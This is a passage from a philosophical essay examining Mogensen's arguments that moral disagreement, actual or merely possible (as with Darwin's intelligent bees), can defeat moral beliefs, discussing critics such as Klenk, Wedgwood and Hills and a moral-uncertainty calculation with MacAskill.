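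That explanation raises a difficulty for Mogensen. Haidt and Jonathan Baron found that their participants considered harmful actions worse than harmful omissions among strangers, but not among friends. If the rural Maya pictured the people in the dilemmas as neighbours, they may have been answering a different question from the online participants, and the disagreement would then come from different assumptions about the facts.

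Later experiments in Fiji show how easily this can happen. Villagers in the Yasawa Islands judged accidental harm more harshly than failed attempts to cause harm, whereas North Americans did the opposite. But when the experimenters first got them to think about people's thoughts, the villagers too judged the failed attempts more harshly. At least part of the difference seems to have come from what people were paying attention to. Translation is another problem. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a critic of a different cross-cultural experiment doubted that notions such as "bad action" and "punishment" are similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare people's answers numerically.

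Mogensen admits that nobody can rule out every hidden difference in factual belief. He adds that when people disagree about both facts and morals, the moral disagreement may have come first, with each side adopting the factual beliefs that suit it. If most moral judgements are quick intuitions, as Haidt thinks, brute conflicts should be common. I find this general argument more convincing than either of the two cases. The Hopi study is still good evidence, because Brandt looked specifically for factual beliefs that would have explained the conflict away.

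### Contingency anxiety

Even if our moral beliefs depend on our ancestry, it does not follow that we should doubt them. In "Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement", Mogensen approaches whether we should by considering the more general unease people feel when they learn that a belief depends on an accident of their background.

John Stuart Mill observed that the causes that make someone a Christian in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about one of his own beliefs. He had chosen to study at Oxford rather than Harvard because Europe seemed more romantic. Students at Oxford came to believe that some statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what their words mean, while students at Harvard came to deny that such truths form a separate class. Cohen realised that he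 believed in the distinction between these truths and others because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it was sound.

Mogensen uses "contingency anxiety" to mean the unease people feel when they learn that they would have held a contrary belief if some arbitrary feature of their background had been different. A feature is arbitrary in this sense if knowing about it gives them no reason to hold the belief.

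Discovering that a belief depends on an accident of background does not always give a person a reason to abandon it. Mogensen gives the example of Albert, who thinks that the corner shop closes at midnight. One night he eats too much spaghetti, cannot sleep, goes for a walk and finds the shop open at 1 a.m. If he were less fond of spaghetti, he would still believe that it closes at midnight. His fondness for spaghetti has nothing to do with the shop's opening hours, but he has no reason to doubt what he saw.

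The problem also isn't that Cohen would have been right only by luck. Roger White, whose 2010 paper Mogensen builds on, points out that Cohen might have had no chance of going to Harvard, perhaps because the United States had blacklisted him for his communist sympathies. In that case, his choice of Oxford would not have been a matter of luck, but he would have had just as much reason to worry.

White suggests that Cohen's worry should be that other competent philosophers disagree with him. If just as many philosophers rejected the distinction, but where they had studied made no difference to their views, White sees no clear reason why Cohen should be any more confident. Mogensen generalizes this suggestion into what he calls the Disagreement Hypothesis: if contingency anxiety ever involves a defeater, the defeater comes from what disagreement shows.

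### When nobody actually disagrees

The obvious difficulty is that some cases seem to involve no disagreement. For example, there are no intelligent bees who disagree with us. Cohen said he would lose some confidence in his egalitarianism if he met an identical twin who had grown up in a moderate household and did not share it. He thought merely imagining such a twin should trouble him just as much. White disagreed, arguing that because everyone is fallible, it is always *possible* for someone to disagree with a belief, whether it is true or false.

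Mogensen answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. You are at a restaurant with seventeen friends who are all experts at mental arithmetic. You work out that each person owes $43, but everyone else says $45. You should clearly doubt your answer. Now suppose you have a ray gun that changes people's minds, and you use it to make them all agree with you. You should be no more confident than before. Finally, suppose you foresee that they will all arrive at $45, and you use the ray gun before they finish. Nobody disagrees with you, but you still have no more reason to trust your answer.

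Mogensen concludes that, all else being equal, a disagreement that is missing only for an arbitrary reason counts as much as a real one. This does not mean that every possible disagreement counts. You can always imagine your friends arriving at $45, but *knowing* that they would have done so is evidence that you made a mistake, because they are more likely to disagree with you if you did.

Mogensen uses an analogy with fingerprints to reject the conclusion that disagreement itself never mattered. Bob's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against him. If detectives know that his fingerprints would be on the weapon, except that the handle does not take prints, that is also evidence against him, but only because actual fingerprints would be. In the same way, merely possible disagreement matters only because actual disagreement would.

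### Why the background still matters

The second difficulty is that if disagreement alone explains why we should doubt our beliefs, where the beliefs came from seems irrelevant. Cohen imagined identical twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Roman Catholic. They meet and argue, and neither is persuaded. Then they realise that if they had swapped homes, they would probably have swapped religions. This seems to give each a further reason for doubt, beyond the disagreement itself.

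Mogensen agrees that it does, because how much a disagreement matters depends on what explains it. Suppose you think a friend's daughter is a mediocre violinist, but he thinks she is talented. You can discount his opinion if you know he holds it only because he is her father, but you should take it more seriously if you know that bias doesn't explain it this time.

Mogensen makes the same point with a case from Jennifer Lackey. You are having lunch with two housemates, Edwin and Estelle, and Edwin insists that Estelle is not there, though you can see her next to you. Either you or Edwin must be hallucinating. You can reasonably suspect Edwin, because you know things about yourself that you don't know about him, such as whether you have recently hit your head. Mogensen then supposes that you and Edwin are conjoined twins and that you know him as well as you know yourself. In that case, you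 would have much less reason to assume that he was the one hallucinating.

Learning that a disagreement comes from an arbitrary difference in background has a similar effect. The other person is then less likely to have been careless, biased or badly informed, which removes many of the usual grounds for dismissing their opinion. Mogensen therefore disagrees with White about Cohen's case. If people who rejected the distinction were scattered at random, Cohen could suspect that many of them had misunderstood it. That is harder to believe if they reject it because they studied at Harvard.

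Suppose you learn that a hypnotist tossed a coin to decide whether to make you believe that a battle took place in spring or in autumn. You should give up your belief, but you would have the same problem if the coin had heads on both sides. It doesn't matter what you would have believed if the coin had landed the other way, since that belief would have been equally worthless. The example counts against the view, which some people would hold, that an arbitrary origin is in itself a reason for doubt.

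Mogensen can accept part of this. He allows that information about origins sometimes matters for other reasons, and gives the example of someone who discovers that she has always been a brain in a vat. But the coin toss is also an arbitrary feature of a person's background, so the Disagreement Hypothesis is too strong as he states it and needs an exception for origins that show by themselves that a belief is unreliable. A debunker could then claim that evolution resembles the hypnotist, but that would return to the arguments from function.

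### Klenk's objection

Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, argues that evolution does not reveal the kind of disagreement that would defeat *all* moral beliefs as realists understand them. He attributes the opposing view to Mogensen and to Tomas Bogardus. For the sake of argument, he accepts that people should become less confident when an epistemic peer disagrees with them. Peers can be defined narrowly, as people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, or broadly, as people who are equally likely to be right.

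Klenk thinks that possible disagreement must be limited to peers because otherwise it would lead to general scepticism. Even if two experts who disagreed found new evidence that settled the question, some possible third expert would reject that evidence, a fourth would reject whatever answered the third, and so on.

He then presents a dilemma. If human evolution had gone only slightly differently, people would still have accepted moral platitudes such as "pain is usually bad". These are the beliefs that realists most need to defend, and every known society accepts them. If evolution had gone very differently, the resulting creatures might reject the platitudes, but they would not be our peers, because they would have different intuitions and so different evidence. If they rejected *every* platitude, we would also have no reason to think they were as likely as us to be right. Klenk compares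 them to a friend who says that you owe $444 for a lunch that cost less than $100. You would assume that she was joking, not that one of you had made a mistake in arithmetic.

Klenk also considers creatures who accept some of the platitudes and reject others. He grants that they might be our peers, but says their disagreement would give us reason to doubt only the beliefs they reject. Physicists disagree about some questions, but we do not conclude that all of physics is unjustified.

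This concession leaves most of Mogensen's position intact, because his thesis is only that evolution can debunk *some* moral beliefs. Darwin's bees would not reject every platitude either. They have a notion of sacred duty, and presumably think it good for the hive to survive. The narrow definition of a peer is also too demanding. As Klenk acknowledges, it implies that two expert mathematicians with different hunches about an unproved conjecture are not peers. But Klenk is right about creatures who disagree with us about everything. As the disagreement grows, it eventually becomes more plausible that they are not making moral judgements at all.

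### Whether possible disagreement can defeat a belief

The restaurant case shows that a disagreement that never happens can be a reason for doubt. Mogensen's principle avoids Klenk's regress because it applies only when we know that someone *would* have disagreed, and we rarely know this about an imaginary expert.

However, we know much less about intelligent bees than about the people at the restaurant. Mogensen's general evidence makes it likely that a very different species would disagree with us about something, but we can seldom infer from it what that would be. Other species might have agreed with us, and it is equally arbitrary that they never evolved, so their agreement should count in a belief's favour if the bees' disagreement counts against it. We would then need a way to weigh all the species that might have evolved, which is uncomfortably like the measure of possible moral truths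 that Mogensen says Street lacks. He could reply that one dissenting species is enough to give us *a* reason for doubt, which agreement from others might then outweigh, but that conclusion is much weaker than the one the restaurant case suggests.

The friends at the restaurant are also known to be good at arithmetic, so the answer they would give is evidence even if they never give it. Nobody knows whether intelligent bees would be good at ethics. The bees' intuitions can count against ours only if a stranger's moral intuition is evidence before we know anything about how reliable the stranger is.

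## When two people's moral intuitions conflict

Henry Sidgwick thought a stranger's intuition did count. In a lecture published after his death, he wrote that when two people's intuitions conflict, at least one of them must be wrong, and a philosopher cannot simply assume the other person is. Unless she can show independently that the other person is a worse judge of such things, she should lose confidence in her own intuition.

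In "Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters", Mogensen defends a similar view, which he calls the Concessive Principle. Suppose a woman believes a moral claim because it strikes her as true, and she knows that a man believes an incompatible claim because it strikes him as true. According to the principle, she has a defeater for her belief. She could overturn the defeater by finding another argument for her belief or by showing that the man is more likely to be mistaken. In a brute conflict she can do neither, because she can't point to any fault of his and the question is so basic that each can say only that their answer seems right. Mogensen concludes that she should suspend judgement.

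### From self-trust to trust in others

The Concessive Principle rests on a more basic principle, Parity of Trust. It says that knowing that someone else has a moral intuition gives you an initial reason to believe what they intuit, and that this reason is as strong as if you had the intuition yourself, other things being equal. The argument runs as follows:

1. People may rely on their own moral intuitions without first having evidence that those intuitions are reliable.
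2. No basic difference between oneself and others could justify trusting one's own intuitions in this way but not theirs.
3. So people should trust the moral intuitions of others as they trust their own, which is Parity of Trust.
4. So someone else's contrary intuition is a reason to give up a belief based on your own, which is the Concessive Principle.

"Trust" here means only relying on what a faculty delivers. In his thesis, Mogensen used a weaker principle, on which another person's intuition gives you *some* initial reason to believe its content. That is enough for a defeater, but not for suspending judgement, because your reason for a belief can be stronger than the reason against it. In the published paper, he treats the two reasons as equally strong, which is enough for suspending judgement.

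### Why this is not a dispute between peers

Most philosophers who write about disagreement discuss epistemic peers, who have the same evidence. People in a brute conflict have different intuitions, and they may have no reason to consider each other equally reliable when they disagree about something so fundamental. A view about whether peers should revise their beliefs when they disagree therefore doesn't settle whether to accept the Concessive Principle.

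On a more modest principle, a contrary intuition is a defeater only if you know that the other person is reliable on questions of that type. This might seem to make contrary intuitions defeaters in everyday conflicts, since the people involved usually agree about most of morality. Mogensen objects that if you consider someone reliable only because she tends to agree with you, a disagreement is a reason to consider her less reliable. He also objects that it is unclear what counts as a question of the same type. He imagines two people whose moral intuitions are identical except about consensual incest. One of them must be wrong about it, so a good record on other questions seems to predict the right answer here no better than chance.

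The incest example proves more than Mogensen needs. If the other person's good record is no guide to the truth about incest, neither is yours, and that already gives you a reason to doubt your intuition. Like-minded people may therefore have to become less confident when their intuitions conflict, even if Parity of Trust is false. The principle matters most for conflicts with people, or other creatures, whose morality is very different from ours.

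### Trusting people who are like us

Mogensen started from the work of Allan Gibbard and Richard Foley. Both held that we must rely on our own faculties without prior evidence that they are reliable, or else become sceptics about everything. They argued that consistency requires us to extend this trust to other people. We learned our basic concepts and assumptions from others, so we could hardly be reliable if they were not. Other people also grew up in surroundings like ours and have minds that work in similar ways.

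On this view, we have reason to trust other people only to the extent that their faculties are similar to ours. Foley thought that disagreement is itself evidence that another person's faculties differ from ours, so we can often keep our own opinion. Mogensen points out that the view would also give us no automatic reason to trust an alien species. He therefore drops the appeal to similarity and argues that a basic asymmetry between oneself and others is unacceptable whatever the other person is like.

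### Having an intuition and knowing about one

Ralph Wedgwood accepts that we may trust our own intuitions but denies that we must trust other people's. When an act strikes you as wrong, you can base a belief directly on that intuition. You cannot do this with someone else's intuition, because you know only that she has it. That is a fact about her psychology, and it is evidence about morality only if you have reason to think she is reliable. If Wedgwood could somehow base a belief directly on your intuition, he would be justified in doing so, which means he is not favoring his own intuitions simply because they are his. His view is also simpler, since it treats other people's intuitions like any other evidence.

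But you cannot base a belief directly on your own past or future intuitions either. Wedgwood accepts that these count only if you have reason to think they are reliable, and Mogensen considers this the weak point of Wedgwood's view. His example, Dancing Intuitions, uses a variant of the trolley problem called the Loop Case. You can turn a trolley away from five people onto a side track that loops back towards them, and it will stop only because it hits one person on the loop. You read the case carefully, and turning the trolley seems permissible. After a cigarette break, you read it again just as carefully, and now turning the trolley seems wrong. It would be unreasonable to side with your present intuition just because it is the present one, so you should suspend judgement.

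Wedgwood could reply that the change shows that you are unreliable, since at most one of your two intuitions is right. But a conflict between two people would show the same thing, and he would then have to accept the Concessive Principle. He could add that your two intuitions come from a single faculty, unlike two people's intuitions. But then you should doubt your intuitions about every trolley case, when it seems that you should doubt only your intuitions about this one. Mogensen concludes that, other things being equal, your past, present and future intuitions give you equally strong reasons.

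Wedgwood could also say that you have ordinary evidence that your earlier self was reliable. Mogensen replies that our verdict does not seem to depend on adding such evidence to the case. This reply is hard to test, because anyone imagining the case already has a lifetime's evidence that her judgement ten minutes ago was about as good as it is now.

Wedgwood thinks his view gets future intuitions right. Suppose you learn that you will one day find it admirably tough-minded for the police to torture suspects. It seems reasonable to conclude that your moral sense will get worse, rather than to start doubting your opposition to torture. Mogensen agrees, but he thinks you can suspect your future self because you know more about yourself as you are now, which is also why you could suspect Edwin of hallucinating. In Dancing Intuitions, by contrast, you know that all you did was smoke a cigarette.

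This answer depends on how well people know themselves. Machuca, in *Disagreement*, cites psychological evidence that they know themselves rather badly and wrongly think others are more prone to bias. In a stronger version of the torture example, you know that you will go to bed tonight opposed to torture and wake up in favour of it, with nothing else about you changed. Mogensen's view seems to imply that you should suspend judgement about torture tonight. Many people would sooner conclude that something will go wrong while they are asleep, but that conclusion would rely on their present view of torture.

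### Whether it matters whose intuition it is

Someone could accept that your past and future intuitions count but deny that other people's do, because they are not yours. To answer this, Mogensen borrows a thought experiment from Parfit. Surgeons divide your brain and transplant each half into a different body. Both resulting people remember your life and have your character. They cannot both be you, since they are two people, and it would be arbitrary to pick one. Yet if only one transplant had worked, you would have survived. A second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death, so Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity.

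Mogensen's own version, Possible Bisection, is about evidence. You know that surgeons will transplant at least one half of your brain, and that the person who receives it will later have the intuition that turning the trolley in the Loop Case is permissible. You do not know whether they will also transplant the other half. If only your own intuitions count by default, this future intuition gives you a reason to think turning the trolley is permissible if there is one transplant, but not if there are two, because then the person who has it will not be you. This holds even if both recipients would have the same intuition. Mogensen finds this bizarre, since a second operation seems to have no bearing on whether you should turn the trolley.

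An opponent could fall back on psychological continuity and say that we should trust other people's intuitions only to the extent that we are psychologically connected to them. Memory is the standard example of such a connection. Mogensen argues that other kinds of minds might remember things in very different ways, so any reliable causal link between mental states should count. But then believing what someone tells you also connects you to her. In a case he calls Gullible Bootstrapping, you believe a speaker's reports of her intuitions even though you have no reason to believe any of them. Each claim you accept connects you to her a little more and so gives you a little more reason to accept the next one, which means you would make your trust reasonable just by being gullible.

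These cases do not fully support the conclusions Mogensen draws from them. Possible Bisection is good evidence that identity itself does not matter. Gullible Bootstrapping is weaker, because an opponent could say that trust requires many psychological connections, more than anyone acquires by listening to a speech.

Neither case rules out another view, on which a person trusts by default anyone whose moral faculties work like her own. She would then trust her past self and both transplant patients, but believing a speaker's claims would not make the speaker's faculties any more like hers. This view is close to Foley's, and it would not extend default trust to Darwin's bees. Mogensen could object that resemblance to oneself is an arbitrary reason for trust. But he already allows people to trust their own faculties without evidence, and trusting similar ones is not obviously more arbitrary.

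### Moral understanding and the value of self-trust

Alison Hills argues that morality has special rules, and that people should aim to understand *why* an act is wrong, because otherwise they cannot act for the right reasons. Someone who takes her pastor's word that lying is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Disagreement does not explain why anything is right or wrong either, so Hills thinks you should not revise a moral belief merely because somebody disagrees with you.

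In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz replies that this does not follow. He imagines Ephraim and Wanda, who both think carefully about moral reasons, but Wanda also becomes slightly less confident when she learns that most people who have thought about a question for longer disagree with her. She can still understand everything that Ephraim understands. Even suspending judgement can help, because a person who wants moral understanding should also want to avoid seeming to understand something false.

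Fritz distinguishes losing confidence in a belief from adopting someone else's, and he defends only the first against Hills. That defense is enough to support the Concessive Principle. Parity of Trust goes further, because it implies that someone with no intuition of her own can have good reason to adopt a moral belief when she learns that another person finds it intuitive. Hills would object to that, but her objection has little force in a brute conflict, where neither side can explain why its fundamental claim is true. In such a conflict, your own intuition gives you no more understanding than the other person's does.

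Robert Pasnau offers another reason for holding firm. He thinks self-trust is valuable in itself, especially on moral questions central to who we are, so we may be justified in keeping a belief even with no independent reason to think we are more likely to be right. Mogensen notes that Pasnau does not say whether self-trust includes trust in one's past and future intuitions. Pasnau has to deal with Dancing Intuitions if it does not, and with Possible Bisection if it does. In any case, the value of self-trust may be a reason to *want* to keep a belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

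### Disagreement about the principle itself

In his thesis, Mogensen wrote that very similar arguments would work for other basic sources of belief. If so, the Concessive Principle should also apply to intuitions about what it is reasonable to believe, including Mogensen's own. Wedgwood does not share Mogensen's view about conflicts between past and present intuitions. If their disagreement is a brute conflict, Mogensen should suspend judgement about a premise of his own argument.

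The published paper leaves open whether its conclusion extends beyond morality. Restricting it to morality would avoid the problem, but the argument gives little reason for that, since Possible Bisection would work just as well with an intuition about knowledge. A better reply for Mogensen is that he has offered a different explanation of Wedgwood's torture example, so their dispute is not one where both sides have nothing more to say.

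### Whether moral facts depend on us

Mogensen doubts that it matters to his argument whether moral facts depend on our attitudes. We should respond in the same way to disagreement about the exchange rate between the yen and the pound, which depends on human conventions, and disagreement about the causes of the end-Permian mass extinction, which do not. He sees a possible exception in the relativism of Max Kölbel, who thinks that two people can contradict each other without either being mistaken, as perhaps they do when they disagree about whether roller coasters are fun. Neither would then have a reason to change their mind. Mogensen suggests that his argument need not assume that relativism is false, and may instead count against it.

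The comparison with exchange rates does not fit Street's kind of constructivism. An exchange rate is the same for everyone, but Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values. Your intuitions are better evidence of your values than a stranger's intuitions are, so a constructivist has a principled reason to trust her own intuitions more. Mogensen's argument is therefore a greater threat to realists than to Street, even though he does not intend it to depend on realism.

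### How often intuitions really conflict

Two colleagues who know each other well may consider a new thought experiment and simply find that their intuitions differ. Mogensen thinks it is much harder to show that a familiar public dispute comes down to a brute conflict of intuitions, because each side believes it has arguments the other should accept. Someone would have to reconstruct the whole debate and show that it rests on premises only one side finds intuitive, and any reconstruction would be controversial.

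Researchers have not settled how common peer disagreement is either. *Moral Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Higher-Order Evidence* quotes the philosopher Katia Vavova's remark that we must eventually "go out in the world and count those peers", but its author knows of no study that has done so. The paper also argues that disagreement with a peer defeats a moral belief only if the believer comes to think her belief is irrational, and that people rarely do.

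This argument does not help much against Mogensen. The paper is about evidence that someone has reasoned badly, and it accepts that strong evidence against a claim can defeat a belief even if the believer ignores it. According to Parity of Trust, another person's intuition is evidence about the moral question itself, rather than about how well someone has reasoned.

### Dissenters who do not exist

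The Concessive Principle applies when you know that another person *has* a contrary intuition, but nobody has the intuitions of Darwin's bees. To extend it to their case, Mogensen needs his earlier principle that a disagreement that is absent only for an arbitrary reason counts as much as a real one.

A variation on Dancing Intuitions supports this step. Suppose you never reread the Loop Case but learn that, if you had reread it after a cigarette break, turning the trolley would have seemed wrong. That should trouble you about as much as actually changing your mind.

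However, we know far more about ourselves than about the bees, and Mogensen uses this kind of difference to explain why you can dismiss your future approval of torture. He would answer, as he did about Cohen, that knowing why the bees disagree with us leaves less room to suspect a hidden fault. But knowing this does not show that the bees' instincts are good guides to morality.

Mogensen suggests that some human beliefs might be vulnerable, including beliefs about property, obligations to relatives, and the intrinsic value of equality, autonomy and participatory government. He traces the last three to our history as hierarchical animals whose groups succeeded by keeping hierarchy in check.

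He also thinks there are limits to how strange a morality could be. The eyes of different species vary greatly, but they all count as eyes because their function is to see. If the function of morality is to promote cooperation within groups, any morality will probably require some benevolence or impartiality. The human belief that we should be benevolent or impartial would then not depend on our ancestry. This still leaves much room for disagreement, since bees that killed their brothers could cooperate very well.

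### Acting under doubt

Someone who has suspended judgement about a moral question may still have to act. Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, pointed out that acting on a claim requires less justification than believing it. If you know that a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, you should not believe that the next toss will be heads, but you might well be justified in betting on it.

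In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) ask how debunking arguments would affect what we should do if they worked. Kahane, who warned utilitarians against using evolutionary arguments selectively, objected that evolution also explains why we believe pain is bad. If evolutionary explanations debunk that belief along with rival moral theories, utilitarianism still requires us to maximise well-being but no longer includes an account of what well-being is.

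Mogensen and MacAskill reply that a debunking argument should lower our confidence in a belief but never reduce it to zero. No future evidence could restore a belief in which we had zero confidence, and nobody should be certain that a debunking argument is sound. They then assume that we should act by weighing moral theories. We score each option under each theory, multiply each score by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results for each option.

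In their example, you can electrocute one person to stop a villain from electrocuting two others. Under utilitarianism, electrocuting the one person scores 25 and refusing scores 5. A rights-based theory reverses these scores. If pain does not matter, both options score 15 under both theories. In the last two rows of the table, electrocuting someone without consent is objectionable under the rights-based theory even if pain does not matter, so electrocuting scores 10 and refusing scores 20.

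| Confidence in utilitarianism | Confidence that pain is bad | Is harmless electrocution a rights violation? | Electrocute | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | No | 11 | 19 |
| 70% | 99% | No | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| 70% | 30% | No | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| 70% | 30% | Yes | 15.15 | 14.85 |
| 70% | 10% | Yes | 14.05 | 15.95 |

Debunking the rights-based theory changes the answer from "refuse" to "electrocute". Debunking the badness of pain as well makes no further difference in the third row, because a theory on which both options are equally good cannot favor either one. Mogensen and MacAskill think this would be true under any plausible rule for weighing theories, including rules that use only each theory's ranking of the options.

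The answer can change back if one of the theories still ranks one option above the other when pain does not matter. With the scores in the last two rows, refusing becomes better once your confidence that pain is bad falls below 3/11, or about 27%. Kahane's objection therefore still matters in cases that involve rights, but not when the theories differ only in how harms and benefits are weighed.

An evolutionary explanation might also debunk utilitarianism, if people arrived at it by extending an evolved concern for their relatives and neighbours. Mogensen and MacAskill reply that rival theories stay closer to those evolved attitudes, so we should lose more confidence in them. In his thesis, Mogensen speculated that reflection might lead any moral species towards impartial benevolence, in which case belief in it would not depend on our ancestry.

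Mogensen and MacAskill's calculation is harder to combine with Mogensen's own debunking argument. They suppose that the confidence we lose in ordinary moral theories goes to the view that nothing matters, which has no effect on what we should do. But if a contrary intuition is a reason to believe a contrary moral claim, some of that confidence should go to rival moral views, which do imply that we should act differently. Mogensen and MacAskill set aside bizarre views about well-being, such as that pain is good, because they find such views almost completely implausible to begin with. But under Parity of Trust, we can't dismiss another creature's intuition just because it seems bizarre to us.
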